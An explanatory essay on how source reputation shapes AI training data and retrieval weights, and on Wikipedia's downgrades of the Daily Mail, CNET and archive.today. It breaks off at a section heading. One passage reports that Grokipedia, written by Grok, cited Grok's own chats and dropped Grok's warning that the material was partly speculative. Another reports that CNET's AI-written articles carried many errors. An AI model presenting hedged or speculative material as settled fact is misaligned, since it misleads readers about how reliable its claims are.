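# How Source Reputation in AI Training Data Should Change When Trusted Institutions Degrade

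## How a source's reputation enters a language model

A language model is a program that learns to predict text by training on a huge collection of documents. Its developers choose those documents, discarding some, using some once, and repeating others several times. AI search tools also select documents whenever someone asks a question, because a model can read only a few of the pages that might be relevant. The publisher's name can affect both choices, either directly or through a proxy such as the number of other sites that link to the publisher's site.

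A newspaper or a health agency earns its reputation by what it published in the past, and developers then use that reputation to judge pages it has published since. This is sensible while the institution keeps working as it did, since nobody can check every page. If the institution changes, developers go on judging its new pages by the old reputation until somebody revises it.

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text from a huge corpus. Retrieval means fetching documents when a user asks a question, so that the model can answer from them. Authority weight is how much a pretrained model or a retrieval system favours a source because of who published it. It is mostly a by-product of decisions that engineers made for other reasons, and is seldom written down as a number. A downgrade is any decision to trust a source less than before.

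### Choosing which sites to collect

Many training corpora start from Common Crawl, a foundation that publishes a free archive of the web. Its crawler cannot fetch every page it has discovered, so it prioritizes sites largely by harmonic centrality, a measure of a site's place in the web's network of links. A site's harmonic centrality is the sum of 1/d over all other sites, where d is the number of links on the shortest path from the other site to it. A site scores high if many others can reach it in one or two links.

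A link reflects what someone thought of a site when they made it, and rankings based on links change slowly. *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (Ostendorff, 2026) compared Common Crawl's site rankings across gaps of up to about 15 months and found rank correlations between 0.85 and 0.92, where 1 would mean an identical order. Most of those sites presumably had not changed much, so the correlations do not show what happens to the ranking of a site that has. But a change of editor does not itself affect a site's ranking, because the old links still point to the same address.

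Centrality was also a weak guide to a site's text. In Ostendorff's simulations, a crawler that could fetch a tenth of the pages collected 0.7 to 1.8 times as many high-scoring pages by visiting central sites first as by visiting sites in random order. With perfect knowledge of each site, it would have collected 4 to 8 times as many as in random order. A high score means that a classifier predicted the page would be useful for training, which doesn't establish that the page is accurate. In a related test of how deeply to crawl each site, the crawler came close to the results of perfect knowledge by sampling three pages per site and fetching more from the sites whose samples scored well. A small sample of a site's pages was therefore a better guide than its centrality. About half of the variation in scores was between sites, so knowing which site a page comes from still reveals a good deal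 about the page.

### Preferring text that resembles trusted text

Reputation came in at the next step, as in OpenAI's early models. For GPT-2, Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, collected pages from Reddit links that had earned at least three "karma", the site's tally of votes. After cleaning, the 45 million links yielded slightly over 8 million documents, which they named WebText. They reasoned that a few upvotes suggested other users had found a link "interesting, educational, or just funny", criteria that do not include accuracy.

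OpenAI did not release WebText, but other researchers built an open copy. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022) counts the sites in that copy and finds that 1% of the domains supplied 75% of the documents. The BBC and the Guardian supplied the most, at 1.5% each, and the Daily Mail, a British tabloid, came ninth with 0.77%. Popularity on Reddit determined this ranking, so nobody had to decide that the Daily Mail deserved its place.

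For GPT-3, OpenAI used the same material to filter the rest of the web. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) trained a simple classifier to distinguish WebText, Wikipedia and a collection of books from raw Common Crawl pages. The classifier gave each crawled page a score s between 0 and 1 for its resemblance to the trusted sources. A page was kept if a random draw from a Pareto distribution with exponent 9 exceeded 1 − s. Its chance of being kept was therefore (2 − s)⁻⁹, which is 100% at a score of 1, about 42% at 0.9, under 3% at 0.5, and one in 512 at 0.

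An obscure site could therefore score well on the filter by writing like Wikipedia. Gururangan and colleagues tested whether higher-scoring text is also more factually reliable. They rebuilt the filter from its description and scored about 9,900 articles from news outlets rated high for factual reliability and 7,700 from outlets rated low. The two sets of scores did not differ significantly (p = 0.085), and with that many articles the test would almost certainly have detected a large difference. Topic had a much larger effect. Among opinion pieces in American high school newspapers, one wholly about Trump and the presidential election scored 35 percentage points higher than one about food.

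### Repeating favoured sources

After filtering, developers decide how often the model reads each source. Suppose source i holds nᵢ tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) and each of its tokens gets weight wᵢ. The source's share of training is then

share of source i = wᵢnᵢ / Σⱼ wⱼnⱼ

If all datasets have equal weights, each one's share of the training mix is proportional to its size. Brown and colleagues chose to sample the datasets they considered better more often, accepting a little overfitting in return. The table uses their published token counts and weights each dataset by the number of passes made through it.

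| Dataset | Tokens, n (billions) | Passes, w | w × n (billions) | Share by the formula | Published share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl, filtered | 410 | 0.44 | 180.4 | 62% | 60% |
| WebText2 | 19 | 2.9 | 55.1 | 19% | 22% |
| Books1 | 12 | 1.9 | 22.8 | 8% | 8% |
| Books2 | 55 | 0.43 | 23.7 | 8% | 8% |
| Wikipedia | 3 | 3.4 | 10.2 | 3.5% | 3% |

WebText2 is the successor to WebText. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) describes it as the same Reddit scrape with links from January to October 2018 added.

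The model was trained on all of Wikipedia more than three times but on less than half of the filtered Common Crawl, so a Wikipedia token counted nearly eight times as much as a token from the crawl. In proportion to its size, Wikipedia would have supplied 0.6% of the training text, but it supplied about 3%.

GPT-3's published figures do not quite agree with one another. According to *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025), a source of S₁ tokens that makes up a share r of a training run of S tokens is used rS/S₁ times. GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion tokens, so a 22% share for WebText2 means about 3.5 passes, but the GPT-3 paper lists 2.9. Rounding explains why the published shares add up to 101%, but not this difference.

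Downgrading a source means lowering its w. Halving Wikipedia's weight from 3.4 to 1.7 would cut its share from 3.5% to about 1.8% and raise every other source's share slightly. A weight of zero removes the source. The weights apply to whole collections, so any newspaper in WebText2 got the same 2.9 passes as the rest of the collection, and a developer who wanted to downgrade one newspaper would first have to separate it out. The same weight also applies to everything a source has published, before and after any change in the source.

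### What open corpora do now

The open corpora of 2025 and 2026 largely no longer consider who published a page. Ostendorff notes that the usual filters use only the text, apart from lists of blocked domains. *CuraWeb* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical example, a corpus of two trillion tokens from the Chinese company Meituan. The paper scores each page on nine dimensions, including coherence, knowledge and reasoning. None of the nine measures factual accuracy or depends on who published the page, and the list of blocked sites covers spam and adult content. The pages come from crawls made between 2013 and 2024, so articles from before and after a newspaper's decline go through the same scoring.

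Repetition now tends to follow those text scores too. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the developer Reflection, describes sorting English web text into twenty tiers by predicted quality, keeping the top nine and repeating the better ones up to about twice. *Olmo 3* (2025) set the pattern, repeating the best web pages up to seven times and dropping the lowest-scoring 40%. Wikipedia had a much smaller share of that model's training than of GPT-3's. Together with Wikibooks, it supplied 2.5 billion of 5.9 trillion tokens, or 0.04%, and the developers used only about two thirds of the text they had. Their stated policy was that small sources do little at that scale and belong in a later, shorter stage of training, so the low share did not reflect a judgment about Wikipedia's reliability.

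Other projects set weights by subject or by position in the link network. *Olmix* (2026) tunes its mixture over 24 topics. Badoni, Chen and Wang (2026), in *Hubs or Fringes*, found that choosing pages by PageRank, the link measure behind Google's early search engine, gave worse models than mixing pages from the most and least central sites. Such work judges weights by how well the resulting models perform on benchmarks. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, argue that text which helped a model earlier may add little once the model has learned from it, and that a text's apparent quality often differs from its measured usefulness. A weight tuned this way could be excellent for its purpose without indicating whether a source still checks its facts.

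Reputation still affects how developers select and weight training data. Olmo 3's developers repeated papers from the preprint server arXiv about 2.4 times. When identical code files turn up in several places, Beam's developers prefer the copy from the project with more stars and forks, which are marks of popularity among programmers. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), a corpus of openly licensed text, lists a separate repeat rate for each named source in its final training phase, such as 2 for open-access books and 0.25 for the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. Developers also inherit older judgements about sources when they reuse other teams' corpora. *OPEN-1B* (2026) uses all its sources at the same rate, but most of its text comes from two collections that other teams filtered and released in 2024.

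A filter that does not see the publisher's name cannot overrate a famous publisher, but it also cannot detect when a newsroom has stopped checking its stories, because the writing can remain fluent. Commercial laboratories publish much less about their data mixtures, so it is hard to tell how far their practice differs.

### Ranking at retrieval

A search tool built on a language model finds candidate pages for the user's question, ranks them and passes the first few to the model, which writes an answer from them. *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* (Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues, 2026) treats the fetched documents as an intermediate variable between the question and the answer. Changing the ranking can therefore change the answer even when the model stays the same.

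Authority weight works differently in retrieval than in pretraining. In pretraining, halving a source's weight roughly halves the model's exposure to it. Retrieval has a cut-off, so if the tool passes on five pages, a source that slips from fifth place to sixth disappears from that answer. An operator can also adjust a source's retrieval score as evidence arrives, whereas a pretraining weight is fixed until the next training run. Brown and colleagues ran into this limit with a different kind of data error. They found that a bug had left some test questions in GPT-3's training text, and they could not afford to train the model again.

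### Four ways a source degrades

Sometimes editorial standards fall while the name and the owner stay the same, as when a publisher lays off its fact-checkers or stops correcting mistakes. The decline is usually gradual and may have no obvious date. The evidence is a rising error rate, which someone has to look for.

A change of ownership happens on a specific date. The buyer gets the source's name, archive and web address, along with the links that earlier readers made to it. Some buyers improve what they buy, so a sale is a reason to reassess the source, but it doesn't prove that the source has declined.

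Political direction means that a government or party begins to decide what an institution may publish. The institution may still have its experts and produce mostly sound work, with the damage concentrated in the subjects that politicians care about. A single score for the whole institution will then underrate its routine work and overrate its work on those subjects.

An institution may have done nothing wrong when someone alters its stored pages or impersonates it with a copy at a similar address. Downgrading the institution would then punish the victim, so it is better to establish which copy is genuine and discard the forged pages. If the altered pages are in the institution's own archive, however, that archive should be downgraded until someone can verify it.

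### Bias and unreliability

A biased source chooses its stories, emphasis and words to favour one side, while an unreliable source publishes claims that are false or unchecked. Either fault can occur without the other, as when a partisan magazine is scrupulous about facts or a newspaper with little political leaning prints rumours. Gururangan and colleagues used news ratings with separate scales for factual reliability and political leaning.

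Slant and unreliability call for different treatment. A developer can offset a slant by including sources that lean the other way, but adding a second unreliable source only adds more errors. People easily confuse the two, partly because readers are more inclined to trust news as factual when its politics match their own, as Gururangan and colleagues point out. The people who rate sources probably share this inclination. Leaving out ratings does not guarantee neutrality, though. When the same researchers ran their copy of GPT-3's filter on the school newspapers, papers from Democratic-leaning counties tended to score higher, but this is a raw correlation that wealth or city life may explain.

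### Two opposite errors

One error is to trust a degraded source for too long, so that a model repeats false claims with a confidence that only the source's past record justified. The opposite error is to downgrade a reliable source under pressure. Companies, governments and political movements all have reasons to want less weight given to an accurate but unwelcome publisher, and they can organise complaints. A careless downgrade then deprives the model of good information on the subjects those groups wanted suppressed.

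A rule that reacts faster leaves fewer degraded sources at full weight but usually downgrades more sound ones. The mistaken downgrades can outnumber the correct ones. As a hypothetical example, suppose a developer rates 1,000 sources and 20 of them degrade in a given year. A test that catches 90% of the degraded sources and wrongly flags 5% of the sound ones will produce 18 correct downgrades and 49 mistaken ones. A stricter test that catches 60% and wrongly flags 1% will produce 12 correct downgrades and about 10 mistaken ones, but it will leave 8 degraded sources at full weight.

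## The Daily Mail: how Wikipedia deprecates a source

In February 2017, volunteer editors at the English Wikipedia made the Daily Mail the first source they formally deprecated, which means that editors should generally not cite it. OpenAI described GPT-2 two years later, and the Mail ranked ninth among the sites in the open copy of the model's training text. The procedure that grew out of the Mail case has since produced public ratings for hundreds of publishers. A developer who wanted to revise authority weights could start from those ratings, so it matters how editors reach them and how much of the web the ratings cover.

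### The 2017 decision

Editors had argued about the Mail since at least early 2015. In January 2017 an editor using the pseudonym Hillbillyholiday opened a request for comment (RfC), a structured public discussion, on whether to prohibit the newspaper as a source. Mayhew (2017) reported in *Wikipedia ban condemned by Daily Mail* that the proposal was for "something just short of blacklisting". Editors could still cite the Mail if they showed a need to use it instead of other sources.

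Supporters gave examples of stories they considered false or invented. The Wikipedian's *What's the Truth, What's the Use?*, a blog post from that week, includes a supporter's comment accusing the paper of making up quotes and doctoring pictures. The comment linked to examples, including some reports in the Guardian, a rival newspaper. The Outline's *Wikipedia’s method for sorting out “good” and “bad” sources is a mess* describes another example, in which the Mail reported the wrong verdict in the trial of Amanda Knox, an American accused of murder in Italy, and included invented quotes and description. Opponents answered that the Mail was reliable on some subjects, that it might have been more reliable in the past, and that Wikipedia still allowed other sources just as bad.

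After about a month the discussion went to closers, uninvolved editors who sum up the result. Because the case was contentious, five administrators (volunteers with extra technical powers) shared the job. One wrote the summary and the other four co-signed it. On 8 February they announced a consensus that the Mail and its website were "generally unreliable". Editors were generally not to cite it, "especially when other more reliable sources exist", or use it to show that a subject deserved an article. The closers also asked for an automatic warning to anyone adding a Mail citation. Mayhew reported that they encouraged volunteers to review the thousands of existing citations.

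Accounts of the vote count differ. Mayhew gives 58 supporters out of 84 editors, The Outline gives two thirds of 77, and the Mail counted 75 votes and later 53 supporters. All are clear majorities, but whoever closes the discussion is supposed to weigh arguments, so a minority with a better case could in principle have won.

BetaNews' *Wikipedia bans use of Daily Mail as a source* reproduces the closers' replies to opponents of the ban. The closers reasoned that if the Mail was reliable on some subject, a better source on that subject should exist too. They accepted that the paper might have been more reliable in the past, but expected this to matter very rarely and left such cases to editors' common sense. They said other bad sources should be discussed separately.

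The first reply works well for football scores but badly for original reporting. One editor told The Outline that they had cited the Mail within the past week because no other source covered the subject. The rule allows this but discourages it. According to Wikipedia's information page on deprecated sources, editors may reasonably assume that material found only in such a source is wrong.

### From one decision to a procedure

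The editors who closed the 2017 RfC on the Daily Mail did not set out to create a category of deprecated sources. In November 2019, an editor on Wikipedia's reliable sources noticeboard asked whether any RfC had deprecated the Mail and complained that "no-one agrees on what it means" (*Reliable sources/Noticeboard/Archive 280*, 2019). Another editor found the word in a second RfC on the newspaper but apparently not in the first. The second RfC upheld the original decision. Some accounts date it to 2018, while Wikipedia's information page dates it to 2019.

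By then a routine had formed. An editor who doubts a source raises it on the reliable sources noticeboard, a public forum. If the source is widely cited or keeps coming up, someone may open a request for comment (RfC). Pointing out that worse sources exist is not a valid objection, since it would protect every bad source from review. Under the rules on Wikipedia's administrators' noticeboard, a discussion typically runs for at least seven days and is ready to close after thirty. Any uninvolved editor who is prepared to justify the result may close most discussions. Editors then record the outcome in the perennial sources list. The list, which they started in 2018, publicly summarizes decisions on often-discussed sources and has five ratings.

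| Rating | Meaning | What happens to a new citation |
|---|---|---|
| Generally reliable | Editors normally accept the source in its areas of expertise | Nothing automatic |
| No consensus | Editors disagree, or the answer depends on context | Nothing automatic |
| Generally unreliable | Editors should normally look elsewhere | Nothing automatic, though other editors may remove it |
| Deprecated | The source almost always falls below Wikipedia's standard | The software usually shows a warning, which the editor can dismiss |
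| Blacklisted | People have persistently abused links to the source, usually for spam | The software refuses to save the link |

A bot also reverts links to most deprecated sources when they are added by unregistered users or by accounts less than seven days old. None of this was in place for the Mail at first. The Outline pointed out in 2017 that a newcomer had no way of knowing about the decision, and the warning began only in 2018.

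Editors deprecate a source because its content is poor. Blacklisting sits below deprecation in the table, but editors usually blacklist a source because people keep spamming links to it, so a blacklisted site isn't necessarily less accurate than the Mail. A developer who turned the five ratings into a five-point trust scale would therefore misread the lowest rating. Some sources have both problems. Wikipedia's *Reliable sources/Noticeboard/Archive 409* records a 2023 debate over whether to deprecate or blacklist the health site Healthline, and the opening question mentioned both fabrication and spam.

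Deprecation also allows some uses, such as citing the Mail for its own stated views or in an article about the newspaper. Editors are supposed to review old citations one at a time, but they disagree about what this means in practice. In a December 2021 dispute on Wikipedia's reliable sources noticeboard (*Reliable sources/Noticeboard/Archive 365*, 2021), one editor defended removing deprecated citations where better sources existed. Another protested that deprecated "does not mean blacklisted and to be removed on sight".

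Any editor can start a new discussion of a source's rating, which can then be raised or lowered. In September 2021 an editor opened an RfC on whether to lower The Daily Wire, an American conservative site, from generally unreliable to deprecated (Wikipedia's reliable sources noticeboard, *Reliable sources/Noticeboard/Archive 358*, 2021). The information page lists three RfCs on the Mail, from 2017, 2019 and 2020. But a source that has improved may have a harder time getting its rating changed than one that has declined, because editors who have stopped citing a newspaper have less reason to read it and fewer chances to notice that it has got better.

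In November 2020 editors deprecated the Mail on Sunday, the Daily Mail's sister paper. The 2017 statement had named only the Daily Mail and its website, but people had not always distinguished between the two papers. Skeptical Science's *This is why conservative media outlets like the Daily Mail are 'unreliable'* defended the 2017 decision with two climate stories from the Mail on Sunday. Editors were right to judge the Mail on Sunday separately, because an error in one paper is weak evidence about another with the same owner, unless they share the staff or practices that produced it.

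### Evidence without an error rate

Under Wikipedia's guideline, editors judge a source by its reputation for fact-checking and accuracy. They consider the article or book itself, its author and its publisher. The Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that runs the site but leaves editorial policy to volunteers, gave published corrections as one sign that a news organisation checks its facts. A newspaper that corrects more errors can therefore be judged more reliable than one that admits fewer. No set error rate triggers a downgrade, and in practice editors cite examples of fabrication, rulings by courts and regulators, and the verdicts of other outlets.

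The Mail replied that the Daily Mail and Mail Online had together published more than half a million stories in 2016, and that IPSO, the British press regulator, had upheld only two complaints of inaccuracy against each. If that were an error rate, it would mean one inaccurate story in 125,000, which is implausibly good for any newspaper. Mayhew reports a separate count of four upheld rulings against each title in IPSO's first two years, but this barely changes the estimate. A regulator's rulings cover only stories that somebody complained about, and many false stories have no victim with the time or standing to complain.

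The editors' list of examples had the opposite weakness. If two publishers are equally careful, one with half a million stories a year will make ten times as many mistakes as one with fifty thousand, so its critics will find examples more easily. Checking a random sample of stories would have avoided both problems.

Even so, a few examples of the right kind can be strong evidence. A misprint can happen in a well-run newsroom, but an invented quotation means that a reporter wrote something without a source and no editor stopped it, which casts doubt on other quotations in the paper that readers can't check. Fabrication was therefore the strongest ground for the case against the Mail, and sensationalism was the weakest, because a sensational story can still have its facts right.

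### The objections from the press

The Mail called the decision a "cynical politically motivated attempt to stifle the free press". It complained that the debate had drawn 75 votes from 30 million registered editors, and that five anonymous administrators had endorsed the result after a secret email exchange. It added that it had told its own journalists in 2014 not to rely on Wikipedia as a sole source.

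The 30 million figure counts accounts, most of which presumably belong to people who no longer edit. The Outline puts the number of monthly editors at 135,000 and says more than 2,000 users watched the discussion. Seventy-seven participants are still a tiny share of 135,000, and some editors complained at the time that nobody had advertised the debate properly. The better defence is that the arguments and the closing statement are public, so anyone can check the reasoning and reopen the question.

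Anonymity makes the raters harder to hold to account, but it also gives them some protection. *The Daily Mail does not run Wikipedia* (TeeVeeed, Milowent and Forsyth, 2017) reports the proposer's claim that people from the newspaper had twice turned up uninvited at a relative's home.

The Times made the charge of political motive more carefully. It conceded in an editorial that newspapers make errors and must correct them, but thought the editors' decision reflected "less a concern for accuracy than dislike of the Daily Mail's opinions". The proposer, Hillbillyholiday, lent some support to this suspicion in a message after the result, which Mayhew quotes. He wrote, presumably at least partly in jest, that he had used "Mail-style tactics", including "flagrant misrepresentation of sources". The message is a good reason for closers to check the examples themselves. Slate's *Wikipedia’s Daily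 Mail Ban Is a Welcome Rebuke to Terrible Journalism* (2017) found little sign of a political agenda in the stated reasons. The Wikipedian also supported the outcome, but warned that editors must judge a paper's facts separately from its views. Whether they manage this is a recurring dispute, most of all over Fox News and the Anti-Defamation League.

Slate had a different worry, that "bans are binary, whereas journalistic credibility lies on a spectrum". It noted that in 2013 the moderators of Reddit's main politics forum had banned links to Mother Jones and the Huffington Post for "bad journalism", although both had published important investigations. The exceptions in the Mail decision partly answer this worry, but they depend on a human editor looking at the particular story. A training pipeline that gave deprecated sources a weight of zero would lose those exceptions and impose the kind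 of binary ban that worried Slate.

The closers accepted the argument that the Mail was once sounder, but one rating still covers everything it has published since 1896, with only a note in the list that it may have been more reliable historically. By contrast, editors gave Lenta.ru, a Russian news site, a dated rating, which applies only to what a source published in a stated period. They deprecated only its material from 12 March 2014 onwards. A dated rating needs a date on which the source changed, and the Mail's critics did not agree on one. The closers were probably right that the Mail's earlier reliability seldom matters to an encyclopedia, whose editors can usually find another account of an old event. It matters more for a corpus of digitised newspapers, where lowering the Mail's weight would also lower the weight of its reporting from the 1930s.

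### Can trusted sources fail together?

Reputation depends largely on what others think of a source. If editors rely on the sources they already trust to judge which others deserve trust, those sources can all be wrong together without anyone in the group noticing. Suppose each source's rating were the average rating of the sources that vouch for it. Giving every source the same rating, whether full marks or zero, would satisfy this rule, so some fact from outside the group has to determine which ratings are right.

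There were such facts in the Mail's case. A court's verdict is on the public record, so the Knox story was wrong whatever the Guardian thought of its rival. People had also won libel suits against the paper. The press was divided over the Mail. The Times defended it, and the Mail had just won newspaper of the year at the Press Awards. If Wikipedia's editors had simply adopted the opinion of other newspapers, they might well have reached the opposite decision.

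Expert ratings of news sites provide a further check on Wikipedia's ratings. *A Comparative Study of Reference Reliability in Multiple Language Editions of Wikipedia* (Baigutanova, Saez-Trumper and colleagues, 2023) cites research that found a high level of agreement among such experts. If Wikipedia's ratings match theirs, the ratings are unlikely to be a quirk of Wikipedia's editors. But the experts read many of the same newspapers as the editors, so both groups could be making the same mistake.

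The objection is strongest when it concerns what trusted sources leave out. Johnson, Liou and colleagues (2025), in *Recommended Practices for NPOV Research on Wikipedia*, point out that Wikipedia can cover only what reliable sources have already documented, and that those sources may be biased in the stories they choose. The Wikipedian recalls that the National Enquirer, an American tabloid, reported that the presidential candidate John Edwards had fathered a child in an affair, and for a time no other outlet confirmed it. Wikipedia's editors argued over whether to mention the story until others did, so the encyclopedia was late along with the outlets it trusted. One true scoop doesn't make the Enquirer reliable, and editors deprecated it in 2019. But a system that learns only from approved sources will also miss what they leave out.

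### Whether editors comply

Editors can override a deprecation with a click, but they still removed citations sooner after a source was deprecated or blacklisted. *Longitudinal Assessment of Reference Quality on Wikipedia* (Baigutanova, Myung and colleagues, 2023) tracked when editors added and removed 4.2 million citations to sources on the perennial sources list. For the 54 web domains that editors had deprecated (36) or blacklisted (18) by September 2021, the paper compared citations from the year before each rating with citations from the year after. The median time from adding a citation to removing it fell from 146 days to 45. The 75th percentile, which reflects longer-lasting citations, fell by only about two months.

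The main result excludes the Daily Mail and The Sun because editors had disputed their status so often. When the researchers added the two newspapers back, most citations to them were long-lived. The strongest evidence that deprecation works therefore excludes the Daily Mail, the newspaper that prompted the practice. The median lifespan also covers only citations that were eventually removed, so bad citations still in place do not lengthen it.

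Sourcing on Wikipedia was improving generally over these years, which could explain some of the change. Before 2018, 0.95% of articles cited at least one of the deprecated or blacklisted domains, and by March 2022 only 0.17% did. The share citing any of 791 sites on an outside list of false and misleading news stayed at 0.65%. A general improvement should have reduced both shares. Editors may still tend to rate the sources they are already removing, and in the most-viewed articles the proportion of such citations began to fall in 2016, two years before Wikipedia's list existed. The ratings probably sped up a clean-up that had already begun.

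### How little the list covers

The perennial sources list contains only publishers that editors have repeatedly argued about. Researchers counted 356 domains on it in 2021 and 1,156 in 2023 with a fuller method. About 23% of English Wikipedia articles cite at least one source on the list, whatever its rating. Most of the web has no rating, which means only that editors haven't repeatedly argued about those sites, not that they are reliable or unreliable.

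Few other language editions of Wikipedia have a list of this kind. In May 2023, 12 of more than 300 editions had one, and only six were keeping theirs up to date. Baigutanova and colleagues compared the English list with the three others that had usable ratings.

| Edition | Articles citing a source on the local list | Articles citing a source on the English list | Domains on the local list | Share of those also on the English list |
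|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 5.7% | 11.6% | 60 | 15.0% |
| Chinese | 10.0% | 11.5% | 211 | 17.5% |
| Swedish | 0.8% | 2.4% | 51 | 54.9% |

Wikipedia's language editions sometimes disagree outright. Russian articles frequently cite Lenta.ru, and Chinese articles frequently cite Huanqiu, a tabloid under the Chinese Communist Party that English-language editors have deprecated. Each community can support its choice with sources it trusts, so the circularity problem recurs on a larger scale.

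A downgrade on English Wikipedia does not carry over to other language editions either. The Mail's website was still cited in 181 editions in 2023, more than any other deprecated or blacklisted domain. Translation may be part of the reason. Among articles that cite at least one such domain, 73% of those in Uzbek and 58% of those in Hebrew began as translations. When an editor later removes a bad citation from the English article, the translated copy can keep it. A multilingual training corpus may therefore contain both the corrected article and several uncorrected versions.

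### An encyclopedia without these norms

Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by Elon Musk's AI model Grok, gives some idea of what citations look like when nobody enforces Wikipedia's ratings. *What did Elon change?* (Triedman and Mantzarlis, 2025) compared 883,858 Grokipedia articles, collected within days of the site's launch in October 2025, with the Wikipedia articles of the same titles. Of the Grokipedia articles, 5.5% cited at least one blacklisted source, compared with 0.6% of the Wikipedia articles. Grokipedia's articles are longer and have about twice as many citations, so each has more chances to include a bad source. It is therefore fairer to compare the share of each encyclopedia's citations that go to blacklisted sources.

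| Share of all citations | Wikipedia | Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Generally reliable | 12.7% | 7.7% |
| Generally unreliable | 2.9% | 5.4% |
| Blacklisted | 0.04% | 0.1% |

More than half of Grokipedia's articles carried a notice that Grok had adapted them from Wikipedia. The rest departed further from Wikipedia's text, and 11.7% of them cited a blacklisted source, compared with 0.9% of the matching Wikipedia articles.

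Judging Grokipedia by Wikipedia's own list is circular, and one of the two researchers works part-time as a contractor for Wikimedia Enterprise, part of the same organisation as Wikipedia. They therefore repeated the comparison with scores that combine several outside ratings of news sites. Sites scoring at least 0.6 out of 1 received 27.4% of Wikipedia's citations and 21.3% of Grokipedia's. Sites scoring 0.2 or less made up three times as large a share of citations on Grokipedia as on Wikipedia, but still only 0.03%. Neither set of ratings covers most of what the two encyclopedias cite. The gap also can't be attributed to the missing norms alone, because a model wrote Grokipedia and people wrote Wikipedia.

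Grokipedia also cited about a thousand shared conversations with Grok itself. The opening section of its article on the Belgian politician Guy Verhofstadt cites one of these chats for a claim. The user had asked Grok to "dig up some dirt", and Grok ended its answer by describing the material as "some solid, some speculative". Grokipedia used the material without that warning.

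## CNET and archive.today: when a downgrade should reach old pages

Wikipedia's editors made opposite decisions about the older pages of two sources that had become unreliable. After CNET, an American technology news site, began publishing error-filled articles in 2022, they continued to treat its older articles as reliable. This was a forward-looking downgrade, which applies only to what a source publishes after a certain date. They chose a retroactive downgrade, which also covers everything from before, for archive.today, a site that stores copies of web pages. After its operator altered some of those copies in 2026, the editors set out to remove every link to the site, however old the copy.

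### Three ratings for one website

Red Ventures, an American marketing and media company, completed its $500 million purchase of CNET on 30 October 2020. In November 2022 the site began publishing articles written by an AI system and edited by staff. They appeared under the byline "CNET Money Staff", which suggested human authors, according to TechSpot's *CNET's AI-generated news experiment leads to Wikipedia downgrading its reliability rating*. CNET reviewed the articles in January 2023, after critics found serious errors in many of them, as well as passages copied from other writers.

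CNET's leadership said it had introduced the articles "quietly" but not "in secret", and paused them "for now". This addressed the complaint about disclosure, but Wikipedia's editors cared more about the errors. In February 2023 they rated the site's reliability separately for three periods.

| Published | Rating | Editors' grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Before October 2020 | Generally reliable | CNET's record before the sale |
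| October 2020 to October 2022 | No consensus | Editorial standards declined under the new owner |
| From November 2022 | Generally unreliable | AI-written articles full of factual errors and of links that earn a commission |

The middle period is a sensible way to handle a sale. Editors knew the day the owner changed but could not agree on how far standards had fallen since, so they recorded the disagreement. A developer could give pages from that period an intermediate weight.

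CNET's owner interfered with its coverage even during the "generally reliable" period. In January 2013 CNET's staff voted to give a trade-show award to a video recorder made by Dish Network. CBS, which owned CNET and was in a legal dispute with Dish, vetoed the result. CNET then announced that it would stop reviewing products from companies in litigation with CBS, and a senior writer resigned. The interference affected few products and CNET was open about the policy, so the good rating is defensible. But the rating is an average over many years, and a reader looking up CNET's 2013 opinion of video recorders would want to know about the veto.

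### Should the owner have a rating?

Two other Red Ventures sites, Bankrate and CreditCards.com, published AI-written articles at around the same time. TechSpot reports that CNET's sister sites suspended theirs as well. In 2024 a discussion of ZDNET, another technology site in the group, grew into a discussion of everything Red Ventures owned. An editor called Chess argued that Wikipedia should "look at the common denominator here, which is Red Ventures", instead of making editors prove each time that the company had ruined another site. The quotation appears in Tom's Hardware's *AI-generated content and other unfavorable practices have put longtime staple CNET on Wikipedia's blacklisted sources*. (The headline is wrong about the rating, since editors had rated CNET generally unreliable and had not blacklisted it.)

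Chess had a point that a company can buy websites faster than volunteers can investigate them. A shared practice is a good reason to suspect the sister sites, but someone still has to check each one.

Ziff Davis, an American media company, bought CNET from Red Ventures in 2024. If editors had rated only the current owner, CNET's articles from the Red Ventures years would have lost their bad rating on the day of the sale. It would be better to record who owned the site when each article came out.

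The sale has not improved CNET's own rating so far. The latest rating period runs from November 2022 to the present, with no separate entry for the years under Ziff Davis.

### An archive attacks a blog

archive.today opened in 2012. When a user submits a web address, the site stores a copy of the page, called a snapshot, which people can consult after the original has changed or disappeared. Wikipedia's editors used snapshots to keep citations checkable. Fact-checkers relied on the site too. When researchers at the University of Amsterdam examined 1,991 fact-checks about the war in Ukraine in 2023, 44% of the archived links led to archive.today and 29% to the Wayback Machine, the much larger collection run by the nonprofit Internet Archive.

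Nobody outside archive.today knows for certain who runs it, and its operator had clashed with Wikipedia before. In 2013, editors blacklisted the site after someone claiming to be its owner used an unapproved bot to add links to it. Editors reversed the decision in 2016, reasoning that "we should at least try un-blacklisting archive.is, and seeing what happens" (archive.is is another address for the site). The complaints in 2013 were about spam and secrecy, and editors did not have to consider forged snapshots when they lifted the ban.

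The 2026 dispute began over a 2023 article on the blog Gyrovague, in which Jani Patokallio discussed who might be behind archive.today. According to Gyrovague's *archive.yesterday*, the archive's operator emailed him on 10 January 2026 asking him to take the article down for a few months, but the message went to his spam folder. From about 11 January, the page where archive.today asks visitors to prove they are human carried hidden code that made their browsers send a request to Patokallio's blog roughly three times a second while the page was open. This is a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack, which floods a site with traffic from many computers at once. The operator told a security researcher that the aim was to raise Patokallio's hosting costs slightly, according to heise online's *Archive.today*. Patokallio pays a flat rate, so the attack cost him nothing.

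Wikipedia's editors opened a request for comment on 7 February. Mitchsavl, in *English Wikipedia deprecates archive.today after DDoS against blog, altered content*, reports that more than 200 of them took part. Some did not want to send readers to a page that would use their computers in an attack. Those on the other side mainly argued that many sources survived only in this archive, and that without the links nobody could check what Wikipedia's articles said.

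### How editors found the altered snapshots

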